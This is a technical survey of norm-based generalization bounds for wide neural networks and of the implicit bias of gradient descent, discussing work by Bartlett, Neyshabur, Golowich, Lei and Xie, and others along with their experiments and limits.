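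Spectral norms help most in deep networks. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, consider layers that preserve lengths in k directions and send all other directions to zero. Each layer has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm √k, so a bound based on the product of the Frobenius norms requires on the order of k^L training examples for L layers. With five layers and k = 100, that is ten billion. For the same layers with width h = 100, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky requires at most about L³hk examples, or 1.25 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

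Unlike the VC dimension, their measure depends on the labels. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, once with true labels and once with random ones. The margins alone looked similar, but after division by S they were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalization gap levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed that growth. These experiments compared datasets and labels on one architecture, so they do not test the effect of width.

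### How width returns through the norms

These norms grow with width even at ordinary starting weights. In the CIFAR-10 example, let the entries of both weight matrices be random with mean zero, with variance 1/d in the first matrix U and 1/h in the second matrix V. These common choices keep the size of the scores roughly constant as the network gets wider. The typical values of the norms before training are as follows.

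| Quantity | h = 128 | h = 32,768 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(P/n) | 2.8 | 45 | 16-fold |
| Frobenius norm of U | 11 | 181 | 16-fold |
| Product of the Frobenius norms of U and V | 36 | 572 | 16-fold |
| Sum of the absolute weights entering one output | 9 | 144 | 16-fold |
| Spectral norm of U | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.5-fold |
| Sum of the row lengths of U | 128 | 32,768 | 256-fold |
| S in the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 210 | 34,000 | 160-fold |

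Each row of U has 3,072 entries of variance 1/3,072, so its length is about 1. The squared lengths of the rows add up to about h, so the Frobenius norm is about √h. With these weights, the "size-independent" bound of Golowich and colleagues grows with width as fast as √(P/n). Rescaling the units does not remove this growth, because the path norm, which rescaling cannot change, is about √(10h).

The sum of row lengths grows faster still. It can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of up to √h, reaching √h when all rows are equally long, as they nearly are here. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows this by writing the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky with a factor of √h in front. A related bound replaces the sum of row lengths with √h times the Frobenius norm. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky showed that this bound follows from theirs and is never smaller.

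As width grows, the norms grow but the scores do not, because the units' contributions largely cancel. Each score is a sum of h terms, one per unit, with random signs and size about 1/√h, so the total typically has size near 1. The peeling bound must hold for every network with the same norms, including one with all its weight in a single unit, where nothing cancels. It is therefore far too large for a network whose weight is spread evenly over thousands of units.

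In general, no proof can remove this dependence on width by using spectral norms alone. Golowich and colleagues proved that when only the spectral norms are limited, the Rademacher complexity can be as large as a constant times √h · s₁ ⋯ s_L · r/√n. When the Frobenius norms are limited instead, the product of their limits replaces √h · s₁ ⋯ s_L. For more than one layer, their construction needs an activation that acts on several units jointly, unlike ReLU, so the result does not rule out such a proof for standard networks.

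*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that doesn't explicitly depend on width and uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, with spectral norms for the rest. It builds on a result for linear predictors with several outputs, which requires roughly 2 to the power B²/ε² examples, where B is the limit on the Frobenius norm and ε is the desired accuracy. A matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. For B/ε = 10, that is about 10³⁰ examples. The first layer's Frobenius norm would still grow as √h at the starting weights above.

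The smallest norms that fit the data cannot rise with width, because adding units with zero weights changes neither the function nor the Frobenius norms. Whether the bound rises therefore depends on which of the many solutions training finds. To test this, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, dividing each norm by the margin. All the measures fell as width increased to 128 units. Beyond that, the measures based on the Frobenius norm and on the sum of absolute weights along all paths rose, and the spectral norm rose somewhat after 512 units, while test error continued to fall. A measure that instead squares the weights along each path kept falling, but its capacity bound contains an additional factor of the width, and with that factor included it also failed to explain the improvement.

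### What convolution changes

In a convolutional layer, the size of the image also increases the norms. To apply a bound for fully connected layers, we have to write the convolution as one large matrix, which contains a copy of each filter for every position in the image. If there are 1,024 positions, the Frobenius norm of this matrix is √1,024 = 32 times that of the filters, and the product of the layers' norms includes such a factor for each convolutional layer.

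Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, replaced the norms of the large matrices with those of the filters. They adapted the peeling argument to units that each receive input from only a small patch of the layer below. Let ρ be the product of the filters' Frobenius norms, with the spectral norm for the last layer, and let k_j be the number of positions that a filter in layer j covers, which is 9 for a 3 × 3 filter. Apart from a factor of order √L and a logarithm of the largest patch size, the complexity is at most

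ρ · q · √(k₁ ⋯ k_L) / √n,

where q is the typical length of a pixel's list of colour values, taken at the position where it is largest. The bound also holds when every position has its own filter, with ρ then using the largest filter norm in each layer. This suggests that small patches matter for generalization even without shared weights.

If the patches do not overlap, the product k₁ ⋯ k_L is the number of pixels. When brightness is spread evenly over the image, q times the square root of that number is about the length r of the whole input, so the convolutional structure adds no extra factor. For a ten-layer network with non-overlapping patches of two positions, this bound is about six million times smaller than the one from Golowich and colleagues' theorem. But practical networks use overlapping patches, and Ledent and colleagues point out that for these the bound still grows exponentially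 with depth.

In their main experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained a five-layer network to distinguish two categories of CIFAR-like images, varying the number of training examples and using explicit regularisation to control the norms. With 10,000 examples, ρ/√n was 0.68 and the generalization gap was 0.013. With about 182,000, they were 0.15 and 0.003. They call this relatively tight, but ρ/√n is only part of the bound. The network's four layers of 3 × 3 filters alone contribute another factor of √(9⁴) = 81, which makes the full bound vacuous at 10,000 examples and probably at 182,000 too.

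Using filter norms removes the number of image positions from the bound, but not the number of channels. A filter matrix with random entries, scaled in the usual way, has a Frobenius norm of about the square root of its number of output channels. In an appendix, Galanti and colleagues added channels to six-layer networks trained on MNIST and eight-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and ρ/√n changed little, although the number of weights grew with the square of the number of channels. They trained these networks with weight decay, so the result does not explain why test error also falls with width in networks trained without it.

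## Bounds measured from the starting weights

A wide network has most of its weight norm before training begins, so a bound that uses this norm grows with width even if training barely changes the weights. The natural remedy is to measure how far the weights move during training instead. Dziugaite and Roy noticed in 2017 that this distance is smaller than the norm of the weights.

### Subtracting the starting weights

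For a linear function with one output, the starting weights have no effect on the bound. The trained weights are w = w⁰ + (w − w⁰), where w⁰ is the starting vector. The contribution of w⁰ to the match with random signs, Σ σᵢ w⁰·xᵢ, is the same for every function in the set and averages to zero over the signs. Only w − w⁰ can be chosen to match the signs. The Rademacher complexity is therefore still at most Br/√n, where B now limits the distance from w⁰, and w⁰ can have any length. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* notes this before considering functions with several outputs, where it no longer holds.

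It also fails for f(x) = V max(Ux, 0). Training changes V as well as U, so even if U stays at its starting value U⁰, the network can recombine the outputs of its h random units to match the signs. Bounds for networks therefore usually keep a term involving U⁰.

Subtracting the starting weights is also not enough to stop a bound from growing with width. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's theorem already allowed this subtraction, but their bound adds up the distance each unit moved, and for h units this sum can be √h times the Frobenius distance.

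### Unit capacity and unit impact

In 2018, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound that treats each hidden unit separately. They defined two quantities for unit j:

- its unit capacity βⱼ = ‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖, the distance that training moved its incoming weights
- its unit impact αⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖, the length of its outgoing weights

Their first theorem is about the set of all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks whose capacities and impacts stay within limits fixed in advance. Let r be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, and let sⱼ be the root-mean-square value of uⱼ⁰·x over those inputs, which measures how strongly unit j responds before training. With k categories and margin threshold γ, the complexity in the general bound satisfies

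R(F_γ) ≤ (2√(2k) + 2) / (γ√n) · Σⱼ αⱼ (rβⱼ + sⱼ).

The proof first removes the ramp loss, which multiplies the bound by a factor proportional to 1/γ. Each remaining score is a sum over hidden units. The best match of a sum with random signs is at most the sum of the best matches of its parts, so the proof can bound each unit separately. Removing the outgoing weights leaves a factor αⱼ. Removing the ReLU leaves a linear function whose weights lie within βⱼ of uⱼ⁰, and the linear argument above gives the term rβⱼ. The term sⱼ appears because the outgoing weights can still scale the unit's starting output up or down.

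A layer-by-layer proof uses less information. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky approximated the whole first layer, then multiplied the error by ‖V‖₂, the spectral norm of the output layer. For one hidden layer, the main term of their bound is ‖V‖₂ · Σ βⱼ, so each unit's movement βⱼ is multiplied by the norm of the entire output layer. The unit-wise bound multiplies it only by αⱼ, which is tiny in a wide network. When all units are alike, the layer-wise term can be larger by a factor of √h.

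Suppose a network has one output and each unit's capacity and impact both equal h^−0.6. The sum Σ αⱼβⱼ is then h · h^−1.2 = h^−0.2, which falls from 0.38 at 128 units to 0.125 at 32,768. For the same weights, the layer-wise term is h^0.3, which rises from 4.3 to 23. If capacity and impact each fall as h^−0.5 instead, the sum is 1 at every width. The bound therefore improves with width only if the product of a typical unit's capacity and impact falls faster than 1/h.

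To apply this theorem to trained networks, Neyshabur and colleagues proved it for a large collection of possible limits αⱼ and βⱼ at once. They also simplified the sum, using the fact that Σ αⱼβⱼ is at most ‖V‖_F ‖U − U⁰‖_F. Their second theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants and logarithmic factors, every such network satisfies

test error ≤ training margin loss + √k · ‖V‖_F (‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖U⁰‖₂) r / (γ√n) + √(h/n).

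The last term is the price of covering so many combinations of limits, since each of the h units has two of its own.

### Which norms rose and which fell

Neyshabur and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to see how these quantities change with width. For each dataset, they trained networks of 13 widths, doubling from 8 to 32,768 hidden units. They used stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size and no weight decay or dropout, stopping when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes over the data. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough for zero training error, but much wider networks had lower test error. Wider networks also needed fewer passes to reach the target loss.

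They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at eleven widths, from about five channels in the first layer to more than a hundred, with data augmentation but no weight decay or dropout. Test error again kept falling as the networks grew past the size needed to fit the training set. This experiment does not test the bound, which covers only networks with one hidden layer.

On CIFAR-10, the norms of the trained one-hidden-layer networks changed as follows.

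| Quantity after training | Change as width grew |
|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of U | Fell at first, then rose |
| Spectral norm of U | Fell at first, then rose more slowly |
| Frobenius distance of U from its starting values | Fell |
| Frobenius norm of V | Fell slightly |
| Frobenius distance of V from its starting values | Fell, and stayed close to the norm of V |
| Unit capacity | Fell faster than 1/√h |
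| Unit impact | Fell faster than 1/√h |

Training also changed the direction of a unit's weights less in wider networks. The trained weights were almost perpendicular to the starting weights in small networks and almost aligned with them in large ones. The rising norm of U in wide networks therefore came from the random starting values, not from training. The starting values of V mattered little, so the bound uses the norm of V itself.

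Neyshabur and colleagues then calculated their bound and five earlier ones, including all constants and logarithms, for widths from 64 to 32,768. They set the margin threshold γ so that 5% of the training examples fell below it. The VC-dimension bound rose steadily with width. The earlier norm-based bounds, including the two that measured distance from the starting weights, fell at first and then rose steeply. Only the new bound fell over the whole range on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, up to networks with about 100 million weights.

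### How much the falling bound explains

Neyshabur and colleagues write that the capacities they calculated are still "much larger than the number of training samples", which makes the bound vacuous (too large to guarantee anything). Their bound is smaller than the VC bound only above 1,024 units. At that width a CIFAR-10 network has about 3.2 million weights, and √(P/n) is about 8, so both bounds on the error are probably at least several hundred per cent. They defend loose bounds as a way to compare networks of different sizes, and expect that methods that make more use of the data could reduce the values considerably. Neal's objection to ranking models by loose bounds applies to this defence too.

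The looseness of the bound also obscures the effect of its √(h/n) term. With n = 50,000, this term rises from 0.05 at 128 units to 0.81 at 32,768, and it reaches 1 at 50,000 units. In the example with exponents of −0.6, Σ αⱼβⱼ falls by 0.25 over the range from 128 to 32,768 units, while √(h/n) rises by 0.76. If the two terms had equal constants, the bound would rise. The calculated bound fell because its other terms were much larger than √(h/n). Tightening those terms enough to make the bound useful would make the growth of √(h/n) a problem. The published version of the paper, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, is more cautious than the preprint. Its abstract limits the agreement with test error to "the range reported in the experiments" and says the bound "could partly explain" the benefit of width.

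Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that √(h/n) was an artefact of the proof, and they gave another version of the theorem for very wide networks. It replaces the term with √(h/(eᵖn)), where p is any number of at least 2. Choosing p = ln h turns this into 1/√n. In exchange, the Frobenius norms become

h^(1/2 − 1/p) · (Σⱼ βⱼᵖ)^(1/p),

and likewise for the impacts. If all units have equal capacities, this is exactly the Frobenius distance, so nothing is lost. If a single unit did all the moving, it is larger than the Frobenius distance by a factor of √h/e. The improved version therefore suits networks that spread their movement evenly.

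Neither version removes the term ‖V‖_F ‖U⁰‖₂, which depends on how one scales the starting weights. With the starting weights of the earlier CIFAR-10 example, ‖U⁰‖₂ more than triples between 128 and 32,768 units, and it eventually grows as √h. To cancel this growth, ‖V‖_F would have to fall equally fast, but it fell only slightly in the experiments. A bound that decreases as width grows to 32,768 units could therefore increase at larger widths.

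The theorem guarantees a smaller generalization gap if training finds weights with small capacities and impacts. The experiments show that it does, but Neyshabur and colleagues do not explain why. Their intuition is that a very wide random layer already contains almost every feature the task needs, so training has less to change (the infinite-width limit makes this precise).

### A matching lower bound

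A better proof could not remove the sum Σ αⱼβⱼ. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that for networks with one output and starting weights of zero, some sets of inputs give a Rademacher complexity of at least a constant times

r · Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ / √n.

Apart from constants and the margin, this equals the main term of the upper bound. The result requires the width to equal the input dimension d and be at most n. It still holds if we also limit the spectral norm of U − U⁰ to the largest unit capacity, so knowing that the hidden layer cannot stretch its inputs much does not lead to a better bound.

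The ReLU is essential here because linear units whose weight vectors are all perpendicular, which keeps the spectral norm small, cannot all line up well with the same random signs. The ReLU lets all h units match the signs at once, since each unit can output zero on the inputs where it would otherwise respond with the wrong sign.

This settles a point that Golowich and colleagues' lower bound left open. When only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity can grow as √h even for ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, at least up to a width of d. Both results concern the worst function in a set and the worst inputs, so they limit what a proof using these norms can achieve, but they do not show that any trained network generalizes badly.

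### Convolutional networks

The unit-wise theorem does not apply to convolutional networks. In 2020, Long and Sedghi proved a bound for these networks that combines distance from the starting weights with the number of weights. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels in the image or on the height and width of the hidden layers.

Let Δ be the distance that training moved the network. To calculate it, write each layer's convolution as one large matrix, take the spectral norm of the change in that matrix, and add these norms over the layers. Let λ be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the scores. If every layer starts with spectral norm 1, the generalization gap (measured in the loss) is at most about

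C · √( (P(Δ + ln λ) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant.

The proof bounds the number of networks a cover needs. A layer that moved by Δⱼ has spectral norm at most 1 + Δⱼ, so the whole network stretches a small change by at most the product of these factors, which is at most e^Δ. The cover must therefore specify each of the P weights about e^Δ times more finely than the desired output accuracy. This makes the logarithm of the number of networks in the cover roughly P times the sum of Δ and some logarithmic terms. P counts only trainable weights, so a filter counts once no matter how many positions it is applied to.

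Long and Sedghi tested the bound on a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding channels to every layer increased P but left the generalization gap nearly flat. Δ shrank as P grew, and they suggested that this could reconcile the flat gap with the bound.

For that to work, Δ has to shrink quickly. The bound contains the product PΔ, so it stays flat only if Δ falls about as fast as 1/P. Doubling all the channels roughly quadruples P, so the distance would have to fall to a quarter. If the distance only halved, the bound would grow by about 40% with each doubling. The term P ln λ grows with P however fast Δ falls, unless λ is 1, and a ramp loss with a small margin threshold has a large λ. For networks very close to their starting weights, the covering argument gives a better bound of order λΔ√(P/n), which stays flat if Δ falls as 1/√P.

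Long and Sedghi also trained their networks with dropout, so the flat gap was measured in explicitly regularised networks. The experiment cannot separate the effect of dropout from a tendency of gradient descent to stay near the starting weights.

*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019), written independently at about the same time, gives bounds with much less explicit dependence on the architecture. These bounds use norms of the distance from the starting weights and become negligible as that distance goes to zero. They also replace the product of spectral norms with the measured amount by which the trained network stretches small changes. Because there is no factor of P to cancel, the distances do not have to shrink as 1/P. But the bounds are flat only if the norms in them are flat too, which again has to be measured.

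### A path norm of the distance

Later work removed the √(h/n) term for networks with one hidden layer. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* did so for smooth activations, which do not include ReLU. Daniely and Granot (2024) covered ReLU, but their bound is hard to calculate for a particular network because its constants and logarithms are hard to track. Both papers measured the distance from the starting weights by the Frobenius norm.

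Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, used a path norm instead. For a network with one output, it is

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖.

This is the same sum of impact times capacity that appears in the first theorem of 2018, but the proof fixes different quantities in advance. Neyshabur and colleagues limited every unit separately, so their proof had to cover the possible values of 2h limits. Lei and Xie limited only three totals: κ, the Frobenius norm of V and the Frobenius distance of U. Covering the possible values of these three adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

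Let A be the root-mean-square length of the hidden layer's output before training, max(U⁰x, 0), over the training inputs. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and for a loss that changes by at most as much as the score does, their theorem for ReLU networks is

test loss − training loss ≤ ( ‖V‖_F · A + rκ + √ln(1/δ) ) / √n.

The first term again comes from V recombining the random units. The second comes from the change in each unit's output, which equals the distance the unit moved times the average rate of change over that distance. The distances, weighted by |vⱼ|, add up to κ. The remaining step is to bound how well the best single unit can match the random signs.

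If all weights started at zero, this last step would be easy. A ReLU unit's output is proportional to the length of its weight vector, so dividing by that length would leave the same set of functions for every unit. With random starting weights, each of the h units has a different set, centred on its own starting vector, and the change in output is not proportional to the distance the weights move. Lei and Xie therefore sorted the possible distances into shells, each with twice the radius of the one before, and handled units that had barely moved as a separate case. Taking the best match over all units and shells introduces a factor that grows only as the square root of ln h. As the width rises from 64 to 262,144, this factor grows from about 8 to about 12. The proof works for any activation with a bounded slope, not only ReLU.

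For a network with one output, the path norm is at most ‖V‖_F ‖U − U⁰‖_F. It is smaller by a factor of √h if all outgoing weights have size 1/√h and only one unit moved. The two are equal if all units moved equally far and have outgoing weights of equal size. How much smaller the path norm is therefore depends on how unevenly training moves the units, or on whether the units that moved most have small outgoing weights.

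Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound for the set of ReLU networks with limited ‖V‖_F and ‖U − U⁰‖_F. It matches their upper bound for the same set to within a logarithmic factor, as long as the limit on ‖U − U⁰‖_F is well above the length of the shortest starting vector. Unlike the 2018 lower bound, it allows random starting weights. It also contains the term ‖V‖_F · A, so no proof can remove that term from an upper bound that covers every V within the norm limit.

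### Bounds below 1

Lei and Xie calculated their bound for two tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST (n = 13,007 training images) and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (n = 10,000). Each image was a 1,024-dimensional vector scaled to length 1. The networks had from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The widest had about 268 million first-layer weights, or more than 20,000 per training image.

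Over five runs at each width, κ was much smaller than the ordinary path norm and changed little with width. With all constants included, the bound on the gap stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. None of the earlier bounds calculated for comparison stayed below 1 in all settings. The bound is nearly flat across widths, so it is consistent with wide networks generalizing as well as narrow ones, but it does not predict that they generalize better.

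The experiments were easier than those of 2018 in ways that make the bound smaller. Lei and Xie stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes over the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The networks did not have to fit every example, and stopping early leaves weights closer to their starting values. It remains to be shown whether the bound would stay below 1 for networks trained to interpolation on ten categories.

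A gap bound below 1 is also a weak guarantee for a task with two categories. Bounding the test error requires adding the training loss, and Lei and Xie used a ramp loss that penalizes every training example with a margin below 1. The total would have to be below 0.5 to beat guessing. On the MNIST task, the constants alone make the bound at least 0.12 at 99% confidence, even for a network whose weights never changed from their starting values.

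How flat the bound stays as width grows also depends on the starting weights. Lei and Xie state that the term with A does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that sets the variance of the weights to 2 divided by a number of connections. This is true if that number is the width h, since A is then about 1. If it is the number of inputs d, the more common choice, A is about √(h/d). With 1,024 inputs, A would rise from 0.25 at 64 units to 16 at 262,144, and the term would add at least 0.28 to the MNIST bound at the largest width.

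The theorem covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie leave deeper and convolutional networks as open problems.

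## How gradient descent prefers solutions of small norm

Bounds based on distance from the starting weights are small only if training ends close to where it began. Measurements show that it often does, but they don't explain why. A short proof explains it for linear models, and researchers have tried to extend this proof to networks and then use it to explain the effect of width.

### One equation with two unknowns

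Suppose a linear function w·x has two weights and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The weights fit the example if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs do, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose lengths are 5, about 3.2 and about 2.2. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from (0, 0), reaches (1, 2), the shortest solution.

This happens because the gradient of (w·x − y)² is 2(w·x − y)x, a multiple of x. Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so weights that start at zero can only reach points of the form (c, 2c). Of these, only (1, 2) fits the example. The solution (5, 0) fits equally well, but gradient descent cannot reach it from zero.

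With n examples, each step adds a weighted sum of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, so the final weights w are also such a sum. Let w′ be any other solution. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so their difference z = w′ − w satisfies z·xᵢ = 0 for every i. This makes z perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras

‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖z‖².

Every other solution therefore has a larger norm. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) gives the same argument for matrices. If training starts from w⁰ instead of zero, the argument applies to w − w⁰, and gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to its starting point. From (3, −1), for example, it reaches (3.8, 0.6). The same holds for stochastic gradient descent, because each of its steps is also a weighted sum of inputs.

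The solution reached depends on the update rule as well as the starting point. A method that adjusts one weight at a time, beginning with the first, goes directly to (5, 0). The bound Br/√n for linear functions is smallest for the solution with the smallest norm, but whether that solution predicts well depends on the data (a separate theory covers the prediction error of minimum-norm regression).

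### Classification and the largest margin

Classification needs a different argument. Once a linear function classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the cross-entropy, so the weights grow without bound during training and there is no smallest-norm solution to reach. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found which direction gradient descent chooses. With labels yᵢ of plus or minus one, let ŵ be the shortest vector for which yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ is at least 1 on every training example. This is also the direction with the largest margin for its length. After t steps, the weights are

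w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows at most as ln ln t,

so their direction converges to that of ŵ, whatever the starting weights.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. When the scores are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). The examples with the smallest margins soon outweigh all the others, so the weights grow in the direction of a non-negative combination of those examples. When this combination is scaled so that its smallest margin is 1, it meets the conditions that define ŵ.

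The theorem requires data that some linear function can classify perfectly, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth loss with an exponential tail. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) showed that the result fails for losses with much heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues add that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, tends towards a different solution.

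Convergence is also very slow. The distance between the direction of w(t) and that of ŵ shrinks as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The training loss falls much faster, as 1/t. This difference could explain why continued training can improve predictions long after the training error reaches zero. However, training may not have to get very close to ŵ. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a proof by Shamir that far fewer steps give a large enough margin on enough of the examples for good generalization.

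### Margins in networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights θ by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks of depth L without constant offsets or shortcut connections have this property. Scaling up θ raises the margins without changing any prediction, so Lyu and Li studied the normalised margin, the smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L.

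Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to ensure that every example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. For the exponential loss, it is

ln(1/total training loss) / ‖θ‖^L,

which differs from the true normalised margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖^L. The difference vanishes as the weights grow. To prove the theorem, Lyu and Li split each movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it, and showed that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction of θ turns.

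They also showed that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every margin at least 1. These conditions are the equivalent of a zero gradient for a problem with constraints. In a linear model, any point that satisfies them has the smallest norm the constraints allow, but Vardi notes that in a network such a point may not even be a local optimum.

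Because of this weakness, Lyu and Li's theorem does not imply that a wide network ends up with a larger margin than a narrow one. If we widen the largest-margin solution of a narrow network by adding units whose weights are all zero, the gradient with respect to those weights is zero. The enlarged network therefore still satisfies the KKT conditions, even if other weights would give it a much larger margin.

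The theorem has other limits. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the version for ordinary gradient descent requires smoother activations. Its guarantees also apply only at the end of extremely long training. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes with a constant step size, the normalised margin kept rising slowly, to about 0.0002. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than in any ordinary training run.

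### Matrix factorisation

The effect of the layers themselves is easier to see in a network without ReLU, trained with squared error. This network computes Wx, where W = VU, so it can represent only linear functions. But gradient descent on U and V gives different results from gradient descent on W.

In the earlier equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, we can write w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ from a small starting value α. The gradient with respect to each u is proportional to u, so both grow exponentially, and u₂ grows at twice the rate of u₁ because its input is twice as large. With α = 0.001 and very small steps, training ends near w = (0.002, 2.5) instead of (1, 2). As α shrinks, the result approaches (0, 2.5), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of equations, as long as training reaches an exact fit.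 Writing each weight as a square therefore replaces the preference for a small length with a preference for a small sum, which tends to leave many weights at zero.

For a matrix, the counterpart of this sum is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches space in different perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The nuclear norm is also directly connected to the network's weights. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the nuclear norm of W equals the smallest value of ½(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F) over all ways of writing W as VU.

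Gunasekar and colleagues tested gradient descent on the problem of recovering a 50 × 50 symmetric matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. They wrote the matrix as UUᵀ, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped, and made U 50 × 50 so that the factorisation did not limit the rank. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fitted the measurements. Gradient descent on U still recovered the original matrix closely when it started near zero and took small steps. They conjectured that gradient descent always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm in the limit of tiny starting weights and tiny steps. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result.

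The conjecture turned out to be false in general. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, filled in missing entries of 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, using products of two, three or four matrices. Every depth gave nearly the smallest nuclear norm when many entries were observed, but when few were, the solutions at every depth had a larger nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank, a measure of how many singular values are substantial. Deeper products were more strongly biased towards low rank and filled in the missing entries more accurately.

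Arora and colleagues explained this by following the singular values during training. In a product of L matrices, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/L. The power is 0 for a single matrix, so size doesn't affect the rate, but it is 1 for two matrices and 1.5 for four. The gap between large and small singular values therefore widens more in deeper products, while the small ones stay close to zero.

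*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a counterexample to the conjecture, a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. Filling the missing entries with 1s and 100s can give a matrix of rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. From infinitely small starting weights, gradient flow instead finds a matrix of rank 1 with entries as large as 10,000 and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

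*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) presents problems in which, with probability at least one half, every norm grows without limit during training while the rank effectively falls to its minimum. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has both off-diagonal entries known to be 1, the lower right entry known to be 0, and the upper left entry free. Every exact solution has determinant −1. If the determinant starts out positive, gradient flow cannot change its sign, so the lower right entry can approach 0 only if the free entry grows towards infinity. As the free entry grows, the matrix gets closer to one of rank 1.

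No single norm therefore describes the solutions gradient descent tends to find, even in networks that compute only linear functions. A bias towards low rank fits these results better, although researchers disagree about whether this bias comes from gradient descent or from the factorisation itself. Randomly sampling weights can distinguish these explanations.

### Why the smallest norm cannot rise with width

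In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that extra units might make simpler solutions available, and a small norm is one measure of simplicity. Adding a unit with zero weights changes neither the function nor the norm, so the smallest norm needed to fit the training set cannot rise with width, and it may fall.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, turned this argument into a statement about test error. Let γ* be the largest normalised margin that any network of a given width and depth can achieve on the training set. By the zero-unit argument, γ* cannot fall as the layers get wider. They proved that with weight decay, the weights that minimise the total objective have a normalised margin that approaches γ* as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Combining this with the bound of Golowich and colleagues, they showed that the test error of these weights is, apart from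 constants and smaller terms, at most

r / (γ* · L^((L−1)/2) · √n),

where r is the largest input length. The width appears only through γ*, so this bound can only improve or stay the same as the network gets wider.

This bound provably does not rise with width, whereas showing the same for the bounds based on measured distances takes experiments. But it applies only to the best possible weights, which training might not find. Wei and colleagues proved that training finds them, but only for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and a modified gradient descent that keeps adding a little random noise.

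Wei and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, using weak weight decay. The hidden layer had 16 to 1,024 units for artificial data and 64 to 32,768 units for MNIST. On both datasets, wider networks had lower test error and a larger normalised margin, though the MNIST results come from a single run at each width.

Another experiment compared training with and without weight decay from the same large starting weights, on 200 artificial examples. Both networks reached zero training error within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the network with weight decay had moved further from its starting weights and had a larger margin and higher test accuracy. Without weight decay, the implicit preference for large margins had too little effect in that time. In theory the starting weights eventually stop mattering, but for networks with L = 2 the norm of the weights grows only as √(ln t), so large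 starting weights can influence the result for a very long time.

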